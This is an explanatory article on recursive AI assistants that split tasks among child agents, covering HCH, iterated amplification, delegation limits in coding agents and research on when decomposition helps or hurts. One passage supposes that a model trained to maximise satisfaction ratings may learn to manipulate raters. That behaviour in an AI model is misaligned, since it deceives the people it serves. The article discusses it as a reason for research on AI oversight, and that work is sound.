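# Task decomposition by a recursive assistant

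## What is a recursive assistant?

A recursive assistant is an assistant that can split its task into subtasks and hand them to other assistants, which can do the same. The assistants can be people, but today they are mostly language models, often copies of one model. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the 2010s as a way to train and oversee AI on work too hard for one person to judge. It is now also a common feature of coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code for a user.

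Suppose a user asks a coding agent to review a program. The agent starts a second assistant to look for bugs. This reviewer finds four suspicious passages and starts a separate assistant to check each one. The record of who delegated what to whom is the *task tree*, with the user's original task at its *root*. An assistant that delegates a subtask is a *parent* and the one that receives it is a *child*, so the reviewer is both. An assistant's *depth* is the number of delegations between the original task and that assistant, so the coding agent has depth 0, the reviewer depth 1, and the four checkers depth 2. An assistant's *branching factor* is the number of subtasks it splits its task into, which is four for the reviewer and one for the coding agent.

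A *brief* is the instructions and context that a parent gives a child. A *handoff* is any passing of work between assistants, whether a brief going down or a result coming back. When the four checkers have reported, the reviewer has to combine their findings into one review, which is called *merging*. The language model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once, limits every step. A brief, a result and the assistant's own working all take up room in it.

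### A multiplication, split among strangers

The non-profit Ought worked out the mechanics for human workers. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each worker has 15 minutes and sees one small workspace. The workspace holds a question, the subquestions the worker has asked so far with their answers, and a space for the reply. The example task is "What is 351 * 5019?"

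The root worker first asks, "What is 300 * 5019?" A second worker, in a fresh workspace, replies 1,505,700. The root then asks for 50 * 5019, and a third worker replies 250,950. The root can work out the remaining product, 1 * 5019, without help. To combine the results, it asks one more question, "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?", receives 1,761,669, and sends that number as its reply. The tree has a branching factor of three and a depth of 1. It could go deeper, since the worker who received 300 * 5019 could have asked another worker for 3 * 5019 and added two zeros.

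The worker on 300 * 5019 does not know that the number 351 exists, that somebody else is multiplying by 50, or what the product is for. The root, in turn, gets 1,505,700 as a bare number and does not see how the child arrived at it. (Ought also sketched a command that would let a worker inspect the whole tree, but the basic scheme does without it.)

Ought isolated the workers deliberately. In a May 2018 talk on the project, it explained that short time limits and separate workers guarantee that no unobserved state builds up in anybody's head. One worker's thinking can reach another only through a recorded question or answer. Ought wanted these records as training data, so that a machine could learn to imitate the individual steps.

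Isolation makes large inputs hard to handle, though arithmetic examples hide this because numbers are short. A worker with 15 minutes cannot read a whole novel to explain why its hero crashed the car, or receive a list with a million entries. Ought addressed this with the *pointer*, a short label that stands for a piece of data. If the root writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the child sees only "What is #1 * #2?" It can open #2 and read 5019, or pass #2 to a child of its own without opening it. A book becomes a chain of pointers, each of which opens to show about a sentence and a label for the rest. Today's coding agents use file paths in a similar way, with the parent naming a file and the child opening it.

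### Recursion and iteration

Splitting is not the only way to get more than 15 minutes of work out of 15-minute workers. They can also work in a line, each leaving notes for the next. Ought calls this *iteration* and writes it, for a task x and three workers, as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where H is one worker's effort. The expression reads from the inside out. The first worker gets the task, the number of calls remaining (two) and an empty starting note. The second gets the task, a one, and whatever the first wrote down, and the third finishes. Applied to the multiplication, the first worker might note that 300 * 5019 is 1,505,700, the second might add the line for 50, and the third would do the sum.

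Every worker in the line sees the whole question, but must be able to read and extend the notes before the time runs out, which makes the notes the bottleneck. In recursion the bottleneck is the brief, because a child sees only the piece it received. Whoever divides the question must make each piece understandable on its own. Recursion also lets the children of one parent work at the same time, as long as none needs another's answer.

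With pointers, either method can carry out any computation, one small step per worker, so neither is stronger in principle. In practice they mix. A human parent who waits for a child uses up her own 15 minutes, so Ought preferred to stop her clock and let a fresh worker take over the workspace when the answer arrives. Several workers then handle one node of the tree in turn, each leaving notes for the next.

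### Humans consulting HCH

Ought presented its taxonomy mostly as a review of work by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano posted the central thought experiment in January 2016 and reposted it on the forum LessWrong in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Ought's notation, it is the case with no limit on the number of calls.

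People who want an AI to act on a person's considered judgement, rather than a snap reaction, need to say what that judgement would be. Christiano proposed HCH as a way to define it precisely, as whatever the person would answer with unlimited help from copies of themselves. Nobody can build HCH, and he did not offer it as a design. He thought the definition had "plenty of problems" but knew of none better.

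The post also lists versions that somebody could build. One replaces the perfect imitation with a prediction algorithm P and outputs P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same system. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a system to give answers that a human, with the system's help, will rate highly. Such systems cannot be more capable than the algorithms inside them. Christiano guessed that the reinforcement learning version could match its algorithm's capability but that the predictive one probably could not. Iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI, grew out of the same line of work.

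A commenter on the post, cousin_it, asked how much a tree of ten levels could achieve if each person in it had one day to think and could ask ten questions. A full tree would have 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, or about 1.1 billion, and their days would add up to about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that this was "in the ballpark" of what it would take to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it doubted it, since one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

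### Why the calls must run out

Another commenter asked how the recursion ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by passing it to the machine, the imitated Hugh does the same, and so does the next one. A third commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails, because it creates an endless chain in which nobody does any work. Vaniver proposed that Hugh answer a question himself if he can, and otherwise ask the machine only about parts of it.

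Without such a rule, HCH has no definite answer. Suppose Hugh always passes the question on and repeats the answer he gets back. Every copy could then answer "7", or every copy could answer "8", and both would fit the definition. Christiano accepted that unless every chain of questions ends, the definition allows a class of solutions, and someone has to rule out the bad ones.

Even a tree that ends can be impractically large. If each assistant splits its task into b subtasks, down to depth d, the tree contains 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ assistants. With b = 3 and d = 3, that is 40 assistants, 27 of them at the bottom level.

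Ought therefore gave each workspace a budget of calls, following an earlier implementation by Christiano. When a parent asks a subquestion, it limits how much of its own budget the child may use. The child returns its answer together with the number of calls it used, and the parent subtracts only that number. Say the root has 20 calls left and allows up to 8 for 300 * 5019. If the answer takes 3, the root has 17 left. A child's own subquestions also draw on its allowance, so the whole tree can never use more calls than the root's budget. A parent whose children run in parallel has to reserve each child's full allowance until that child answers.

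### Delegation in current products

In a present-day agent, delegation is a tool call, like reading a file or searching the web. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the manual for this feature of the Hermes agent, gives an example. The parent agent calls a function with two pieces of text, a goal ("Debug why tests fail") and some context (the error message and the line it came from). Hermes starts a child agent with an empty conversation and its own terminal session. The child works through the problem, and only its final summary enters the parent's context window.

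The child receives almost no information beyond its brief. Nous Research gives the example of "Fix the error", which doesn't tell the child which error to fix. Its better version names the file and line, explains that a function returns nothing when a header is missing, and gives the project's location and Python version. Ought's workers were isolated in the same way, but some assistants give a child more context. Hermes includes the project's standing instructions, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually does too. Claude Code can also start a *fork*, a child that inherits the parent's entire conversation, for tasks where any other child would need too much background.

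Products differ widely in how deep the tree may go. As of late November 2026, Claude Code by default allows assistants to be nested up to three layers below the main conversation, which is depth 3 in the terms used here, and users can raise or lower this limit. An ordinary child at the limit does not receive the delegation tool, so it has to do the work itself. Anthropic's example of useful nesting is a reviewer that starts a verifier for each finding, which needs only depth 2.

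Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was stricter earlier in the year. In the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*, the default maximum depth was 1, so the root could have children but no grandchildren, and a reviewer would have had to check its own findings. OpenAI advised users to keep that default unless they specifically needed recursion, because with a higher limit a broad instruction to delegate could cause repeated rounds of splitting, which would use more and more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and time. By September, OpenAI's published list of Codex settings no longer included maximum depth. The only limit still listed was on how many assistants may be open at once, though Codex may still limit depth. For developers who build directly on OpenAI's models, *Multi-agent* sets no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of assistants, and by default allows three to be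 active at a time across the entire tree.

A cap on simultaneous work is weaker than Ought's budget. Claude Code stops new delegations by default once 20 assistants are running, but Anthropic sets no limit on how many may run over a whole session, so a tree can keep growing as long as old branches finish. The children's requests do count towards the user's ordinary usage limits. A cap that applies to each assistant separately still lets the total multiply. OpenClaw, another agent program, allows each assistant five active children by default, so five children can together have twenty-five of their own. A parent in Hermes doesn't divide an allowance among its children. Nous Research gives every child the same ceiling, 250 rounds of tool use unless the user changes it, and the parent cannot set a smaller one for a smaller job.

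### Handing down and asking up

A parent that delegates gets labour and a fresh context window. Its *delegation policy* is the rule, written or learned, that it uses to decide whether to delegate. Delegation cannot supply permission, or information that none of the assistants can find. If the task had been "What is 351 times our usual price?", the root's children would not have known the price unless it was in a file they could open. Without such a file, an assistant would have had to ask. A *help request* is a question that an assistant sends to its parent or to a person, for missing information or for permission. The need for permission is clearest with a *reserved action*, one that the user has told the assistant not to take without approval.

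Ought's basic scheme has no such channel, although Ought mentioned clarifying questions as a possible addition. The products treat requests for information and requests for permission differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic removes the tool for asking the user questions from every child except a fork, and Hermes children lack theirs too. A child that is missing a fact can usually only say so in its result and leave the parent to ask. Requests for permission do reach the user. When a child in Claude Code needs approval for a step, the prompt appears in the user's main session with the child's name. Codex does much the same in an interactive session. If nobody is there to answer, the action fails and Codex passes the error back to the parent.

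## Why can splitting a task make it solvable?

Splitting a task can help in four ways. The pieces may be easier than the whole. Each child starts with a nearly empty context window, and several children can work at once. Splitting can also help people train a model on tasks that nobody can judge as a whole, because they can build the training signal from judgements about small pieces. An assistant can get one of these benefits without the others, and many experiments measure several of them together.

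### Easier subproblems

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a calculation needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results, as a person does with pen and paper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured how much this helped GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 - 3) * 7) * 6, which had one to three levels of nesting. In one version, GPT-3 received ten example problems with only their answers. In the other, the examples worked outwards from the innermost bracket, one operation at a time, and GPT-3 did the same.

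Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% with one level of nesting, and from 1.6% to 17% with three. EleutherAI also padded the short version with spaces so that the model processed as many tokens as in the long one. Accuracy fell slightly, so extra processing alone did not explain the gains. All the steps came one after another in a single context window, so the gains did not come from fresh windows or parallel work either.

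A harder test used separate queries, as a recursive assistant would. The problems defined functions in terms of one another, so that finding h(1) required two values of g, each of which required two values of f. GPT-3 answered one query to list the values it needed and another to combine them. It got 22% of the simplest problems right, compared with 3% when it answered directly. On the most deeply nested problems, it got 0.9% right, compared with zero.

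Worked steps did not help GPT-3 on a set of multiple-choice word problems. It scored between 21% and 22% with or without them, and guessing would have scored 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the hard part, such as recognising that distance is speed times time, was still contained in a single step. Splitting a task helps only if it breaks up the part that is too hard. Current models can solve all of these problems easily, so only harder ones would now show a benefit.

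### A fresh context window for each child

A long input may not fit into the context window, and even if it does, models tend to give worse answers as the window fills up. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, dealt with both problems by keeping the input out of the window.

Their system stores the input as a variable, a named piece of data in a running Python session. The root model receives the question, the input's length and a short sample of its beginning. It writes a few lines of Python, the session runs them, and the model gets back a shortened version of the printed output. The code can search the text for a word, print a passage, or call a model on any piece and save the answer in another variable. The cycle repeats until the root model gives its final answer, which can be the contents of a variable.

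One of the benchmarks, OOLONG, provides a long list of questions and a query about the whole list, such as how many of the questions are about places. The root can answer without reading most of the list itself by writing a loop that splits the list into batches, has a child label each batch, and counts the labels.

The variable serves the same purpose as Ought's pointers. The loop also lets an agent delegate far more subtasks than the few it could if it had to write out every brief in words. Three lines of code can start thousands of calls, one for every line of the input or even for every pair of lines.

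Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls the root made. GPT-5's context window holds 272,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 on questions about program code, questions that require searching 1,000 documents, OOLONG, and OOLONG-Pairs, a variant in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent.

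| System | Code | Document search | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, depth 0 (no calls) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
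| Recursive system, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive system, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive system, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on document search because the documents did not fit in its context window. The depth-0 system scored 88 without delegating, and OpenCode scored highest when it was given the documents in a file. On this task and on code, most of the benefit came from keeping the input outside the context window.

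Delegation mattered more where the answer depended on almost everything in the input. Without a model to call, the program had to guess labels from keywords, and it did worse on OOLONG than GPT-5 alone. Letting it call a model raised its score from 36 to 56. On OOLONG-Pairs, which fits easily into GPT-5's context window, the score rose from almost zero for GPT-5 alone to 76 at depth 3. The benchmark has only 20 questions, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The small differences between depths in the other columns may well be. Depth also helps only if the model is good enough. With the weaker Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG scores fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2, as mistakes in its code spread to further calls.

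On OOLONG, the depth-1 system cost an average of $0.43 per question, about three times as much as GPT-5 alone. The median run was cheaper than a plain GPT-5 call, but a few long runs that made little progress raised the average.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on problems that are short to state but need long reasoning over many connected parts. GPT-5.2 alone solved 39% of them, the depth-1 system 51%, and the same system with hints on how to divide each problem 66%. Without the hints, the system did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone in mathematics (6% against 26%) and computer science (11% against 40%), but with them it did better in both. The model needed a good way to divide the problem as well as the ability to delegate.

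#### Delegation without code

In the Python system, it is hard to separate the effect of the model's children from the effect of its code. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, removed the code. Each assistant has two tools, one that reads a chosen stretch of a document and one that starts a copy of the assistant with a written brief. Every copy has a context window of only 8,000 tokens. Untrained models used these tools poorly, so Sandlund trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on worked examples.

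The examples showed two main ways to divide a document. When order doesn't matter, each assistant splits its part in half and gives the halves to two children, until the parts are short enough to read. When order does matter, an assistant reads one part, updates the running notes, and passes them to a child with the rest of the document. This second method is close to Ought's iteration, with each worker calling the next.

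One training question is how many sections of a document contain more "named" sentences (those with a proper noun) than unnamed ones. Each child has to return the number of named and unnamed sentences for every section in its stretch of the document. The parent can't just add up the children's answers to the original question, because a section may begin in one child's stretch and end in another's. The root must work this out at the start and write it into a brief that passes down through every level.

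As OOLONG documents grew longer, the small model, which split the task, lost fewer points than GPT-5.4. On documents of 10,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 led by 71.8 to 60.6. At 320,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 read the whole document in a window of one million tokens and scored 47.9, while the small model scored 47.0. Sandlund describes the two as equally strong beyond 40,000 tokens, which slightly overstates the small model's performance, since GPT-5.4 was nine points ahead at 160,000. Each score is based on only 30 questions.

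Short windows can also save computation. In a standard language model, the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length. Forty children that read 8,000 tokens each therefore do, together, about a fortieth as much of this work as one model that reads all 320,000, not counting the work of the assistants that merge their answers.

In an older comparison, ReDel's *EMNLP Demo Experiments* used GPT-4o to test a toolkit for building recursive assistants. On questions that drew on several Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o working alone scored 0.361 with a context window of about 8,000 tokens and 0.394 with one of 128,000. With delegation and the smaller window, it scored 0.426, so on this test delegation raised the score more than a window sixteen times as long did.

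### What recursion makes computable

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) worked out what a model could compute if the size of its context window were the only limit. Their theoretical model has two commands. *Call* pauses the current context and opens a new one for a subtask. *Return* closes that context and adds only its answer to the parent's. Paused contexts are stored, so the total text can be enormous even though the model reads only one short context at a time. If the window holds S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input, what the model can compute depends on how deeply calls may nest.

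Without recursion, every intermediate step stays in the context window, so the window's length limits the length of the calculation. A model with a window of length S can carry out any computation of roughly S steps, but not one that takes an ordinary computer much more than S² steps.

**Constant depth.** Calls may nest only to some fixed level, however large the task. The model can now discard finished work, so it is limited by memory, not time. It can solve any problem whose working notes fit into about S tokens at every moment, even if the solution takes vastly more than S steps. For example, it can try every combination of a padlock, because it only has to remember the current one. Repeated summarising achieves exactly the same, and Yang and colleagues proved that no method that stays within a single context can do better.

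With unlimited recursion depth, the model can carry out computations whose length grows exponentially with S, including many whose notes would never fit into the window. It does this by asking about one tiny part of the computation at a time. Imagine a simple computer whose memory is a row of cells. The contents of cell 40 at step 1,000 depend only on the contents of cells 39, 40 and 41 at step 999, and the model can ask a child about each of those. Each context has to hold only the input, a cell number, a step number and a few answers. Adding one digit to the step number allows a computation ten times as long.

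Yang and colleagues also showed that a more elaborate program around the model, with extra tools or several kinds of assistant, does not raise these limits if the window and depth stay the same.

Ought had found that iteration and recursion were equally powerful in principle, which seems to contradict this, but Ought's pointers let a worker's notes refer to unlimited stored data, whereas here the notes have to fit into the window. A coding agent that can save files is closer to Ought's case, so the theorem about constant depth doesn't imply that Claude Code, with its default of three levels, can do no more than an agent that summarises.

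These results are about what can be computed, and they ignore how much computation this takes. If every question about a cell leads to three more, going back just 20 steps takes 3²⁰ calls at the lowest level, or about 3.5 billion. Most are repeats, since the whole tree contains only 441 different questions. Saving answers would remove the repeats, but the basic model doesn't include this. The tree is also extremely deep, because answering a question about step 1,000 requires an answer about step 999, and so on back to the start.

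The proofs also don't account for reliability. They show that a fixed-size language model exists that follows the procedure perfectly, but not that training would produce one. A real model makes mistakes, and these can spread to the final answer.

#### Two experiments with trained models

Yang and colleagues tried the idea on logic puzzles in which the solver must decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to work by trial and error. The model assigns a value to one variable and calls itself on the simplified puzzle. If that call reports failure, it tries the opposite value. The model reached 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, without special training, scored 70%, 55% and 49%. The comparison favours the trained model, but it was trained only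 on easy and medium puzzles, so its method carried over to the hard ones to some extent.

A second experiment, on Go positions on a 4×4 board, makes a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues trained three models of the same size to reproduce the same searches, produced by a program that solves these positions exactly. One model wrote the whole search into a single growing text, another could erase parts and keep summaries, and the third was recursive. On positions similar to those in training, they reproduced 73%, 71% and 92% of the searches correctly, respectively. They needed contexts of up to 16,356, 595 and 54 tokens. On searches longer than any in training, the scores fell to 1%, 6% and 39%, so even the recursive model got most of them wrong.

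#### What isolation hides

A later paper by the same group and one other colleague, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), suggests one reason why recursive models do better on longer problems. Yang, Li and colleagues trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Here, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

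A model that reads the whole calculation can learn shortcuts from it. If the right answer often happens to match a number a few lines earlier, copying that number is simpler than calculating, and training tends to favour the simplest rule that fits the examples. The shortcut fails when the surrounding text changes. A child that receives only "square(4)" has no surrounding text to copy from, so it has to learn to square the number.

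Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations up to a quarter longer, the recursive model scored 99% and the other scored 79%. On those two to two and a half times the training length, the recursive model still scored 99%, while the other scored 11%. Beyond five times the training length, the recursive model's score fell to 76%, partly because some pieces were longer than any it had trained on. Isolation protects a model when familiar pieces appear in an unfamiliar whole, but not necessarily when the pieces themselves are unfamiliar. When the test problems resembled the training problems and there was plenty of training data, isolation made almost no difference.

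### Parallel work

The Python system described above made its calls one after another, so none of its advantage came from parallel work. Working in parallel can let an assistant finish a large task by a deadline, or try many approaches to a problem when nobody knows which will succeed, but it doesn't make any piece easier.

If k children take times t₁ to tₖ, doing their work in sequence takes the sum of those times. In parallel it takes as long as the slowest child, plus a time s for merging. The speedup is therefore

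(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ) / (max(t₁, …, tₖ) + s)

*Orchestra-o1* (2026), a paper on a system for coordinating agents, proves that this speedup can never exceed k. It reaches k only if every child takes equally long and merging takes no time. Suppose that three of the reviewer's four checkers need 10 minutes each, the last needs 30, and merging takes 2. Running the checkers in parallel takes 32 minutes in total, while running them one after another takes 62 if the reviewer still has to merge. The formula doesn't count merging in the sequential time, so it gives a speedup of 60/32, or about 1.9.

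A fifth checker would help only if it took over part of the 30-minute job. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on training teams of research agents, makes the same point and warns that repeated work can inflate the calculated speedup. If the fifth checker just repeated one of the 10-minute checks, the total work would rise to 70 minutes and the calculated speedup to 2.2, but the user would wait as long as before and pay for more work.

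Children also have to avoid interfering with each other's work. Two agents that edit the same file produce conflicting changes, which take a lot of work to sort out. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to turn mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. Without being told to, the root agent ran three to five children at a time, gave each its own set of files, merged their changes when they finished, and rebuilt the entire project to check that everything still fitted together.

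Some developers train models directly to work in parallel. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach its Kimi K2.5 model to start up to 100 child agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the reward included a bonus for parallelism whose weight changed during training.

In the largest example so far, OpenAI proved in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Metz reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that the work involved 10,000 agents. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about a century of work by one agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. According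 to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning while OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between the groups, so the agents did not form one self-managing tree.

A month later, OpenAI published results on hundreds more open problems, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, far too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents. A strong model can evidently solve many hard problems without a swarm, so the Navier–Stokes proof alone doesn't show how much the swarm contributed.

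### A training signal for tasks nobody can judge whole

Splitting can also help while a model is still in training, when developers need some way to tell it whether its answers are good. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can watch and judge driving. But no single person can work through all the consequences of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, and waiting to see how a design turns out would take a decade for each example. Developers might instead use something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but a model trained hard enough to maximise satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

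Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification* as a way round this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A human expert, H, may consult copies of a model in training, X, and together they form a system written Amplify^H(X). X learns to imitate this system's answers, which makes X a better helper. This improves the system, which then gives X better answers to imitate.

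Since human time is expensive, the method also trains a second model, H′, to stand in for the expert. Four processes run side by side:

1. The expert receives a question, asks X a series of subquestions, and combines the replies into an answer. The system records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what the expert would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes the expert's place and, with the help of X, answers many more questions.
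4. X trains on those questions and answers, and learns to give the answers directly, without splitting anything.

One test task shows how X improves. The task is to find where one of 64 items ends up after the same shuffle is applied k times. The expert can look up the effect of one shuffle. To find an item's position after four shuffles, the expert asks X where it is after two, then asks where an item in that position would be after two more.

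At the start, X answers at random and is no help. The expert can still handle two or three shuffles by looking up one shuffle at a time, and X learns to answer those questions in one step. Two such answers are enough for the expert to work out four shuffles, so X learns four. The range keeps doubling until X can answer questions about 63 shuffles, although nobody gave it the correct answer to such a question.

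Each round of training uses only one level of splitting, but the levels build up over many rounds. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers that an enormous tree of experts would give, much like the tree in Christiano's HCH. The finished model answers in one step, without using the tree, and may have learned a method quite unlike the expert's.

#### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. Besides the shuffles, X had to find the shortest path through a network, evaluate a variable defined by a chain of other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. For comparison, they trained a model on the correct answers using ordinary supervised learning.

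OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, and by that measure the experiments succeeded. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than supervised learning. It needed about twice as much computation per question because it had to produce its own training answers. The expert supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per task, while supervised learning required tens of millions of correct answers.

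The "expert", however, was a short program that always split the problem correctly. The experiments show that the training loop can work even though X is imitating a target that keeps changing. They provide no evidence that people can split up real tasks like the transit decision, and Christiano and colleagues said so.

Splitting a task among copies of the assistant, X, may make it solvable. A person comparing two transit designs could ask separate copies about building costs, likely passenger numbers and the effect on particular neighbourhoods, and then weigh up the answers. The split doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one alone, X still has something better to imitate. Human organisations often do better than individuals even though their members have careers and rivalries to manage. Copies of X don't have these handicaps, and they can also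 work one after another.

The argument, as OpenAI summarized it, requires that a person can do very small pieces of the task, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and can divide a larger piece into smaller, clearer ones. OpenAI's example was defending a computer network, which it divided into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The last piece is harder to hand off because it depends on the other two. Eight years later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists iterated amplification among the main proposals for overseeing AI, and still describes it as an open question which tasks people can usefully split.

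## Which tasks get worse when they are split?

Splitting a task adds work. The parent has to divide the task, write the briefs and merge the results, and it can make mistakes at each step. This extra work is smallest when the task is *separable*, meaning that its parts don't depend on each other. No child then needs to know what another child found or decided. A short brief is enough to explain each part, and the parent can merge the results without redoing the work behind them.

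Whether a task can be split well depends partly on how the parent words the briefs. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one child receives 2, 5 and 9, and another receives 3, 8 and 11. If each child returns the second-smallest number in its part, the parent gets 5 and 8. The right answer is 3, which neither child reported. If the parent instead asks each child for its *two* smallest numbers, it gets 2, 5, 3 and 8, and can pick out the 3.

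Xu and colleagues measure what a system keeps of a perfect score when it splits a task, and write it as a product:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model)

Here ρ(task) is the fraction of the perfect score that would remain if every child followed its brief perfectly and the parent merged the results as well as possible. It is low with the bad briefs above, because the parent can't recover a number that no child sent. Imperfect merging lowers ρ(merging), and the children's mistakes lower ρ(model). If the three values are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, multiplying them shows that the system keeps 77% of the perfect score. Better models can't raise ρ(task), which improves only if the parent divides the work differently or asks for different results.

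A single model that reads the whole input doesn't have to merge partial results. But Xu and colleagues prove that splitting does better beyond some input length if the single model's losses grow faster than linearly with length and each fixed-size piece adds only a limited loss.

### Company boards and shared code

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a task that is easy to split. The user wants the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The search for one company's board doesn't depend on the search for another's, each child agent can be briefed in one sentence, and the results can be merged by joining lists. Anthropic's system found the answers by dividing the companies among child agents, while a single agent, which did its searches one after another, failed.

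Changes to the same piece of code are much harder to separate. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to one program. In one of the 652 tasks, both features changed the code that converts images for storage. One agent had to make images editable and the other to add backups. Each feature is easy to describe, but the right way to write it depends on what the other agent is doing to the same lines. The agents worked on separate copies, and a separate program then merged their changes and tested both features.

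Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that added both features itself. The paired agents could message each other at any time, and their messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. The agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful, and broke their agreements.

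Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to overlap, and the two agents had no parent. A parent could have given both features to one child or repaired the merged code. The result therefore shows how badly a poor division of work can turn out, but it is weaker evidence about coding in general. The mathematics project in the previous section mostly avoided this problem by giving each child its own files.

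### Long contexts against handoffs

In theory, a single agent should do better than a team. A summary can't contain more information about a document than the document itself, so an agent that reads a child agent's summary has at most as much information as one that reads the original. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) develops this argument and reports tests on questions that require several linked facts. When both used the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams in all three model families tested.

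Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that the argument assumes an agent uses a long text as effectively as a short one. They compare the attention tax, which is the increase in an agent's mistakes as its context window fills up, with the handoff tax, which is the information that may be lost when the work is passed to a fresh agent to avoid those mistakes.

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction at a time, with each transaction adding 400 tokens to its context. With the numbers they chose for illustration, the agent has about a 1% chance of failing on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. A handoff costs about a 2% chance of failure, and the new agent starts with a 300-token summary. If every step has to succeed, their formula gives these chances of finishing the whole ledger correctly:

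| Transactions | One agent | New agent every 5 transactions | New agent every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Splitting the work makes little difference or does harm on a short ledger, but helps a great deal on a long one. Even on a long ledger, using a new agent for every transaction works less well than using one for every five, because it requires so many handoffs.

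Anchan and Sen then measured both drawbacks for a real language model on a ledger task, and predicted that switching to a new agent every five steps would beat using a single agent on ledgers of more than about 10 steps. It did so at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They tested only one model on one task, and no ledger shorter than 20 steps, so they did not confirm the length at which splitting starts to help. The agents also worked in sequence, like the workers in Ought's iteration, so no parent had to merge their results.

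In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) looked for the best number of pieces to split a task into when some parts are separable and others are dependent. To work out the value-added tax on a sale between two countries, an agent has to classify the goods, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the customer must account for the tax. The rate and the exemptions can be checked at the same time, but the last decision depends on everything before it.

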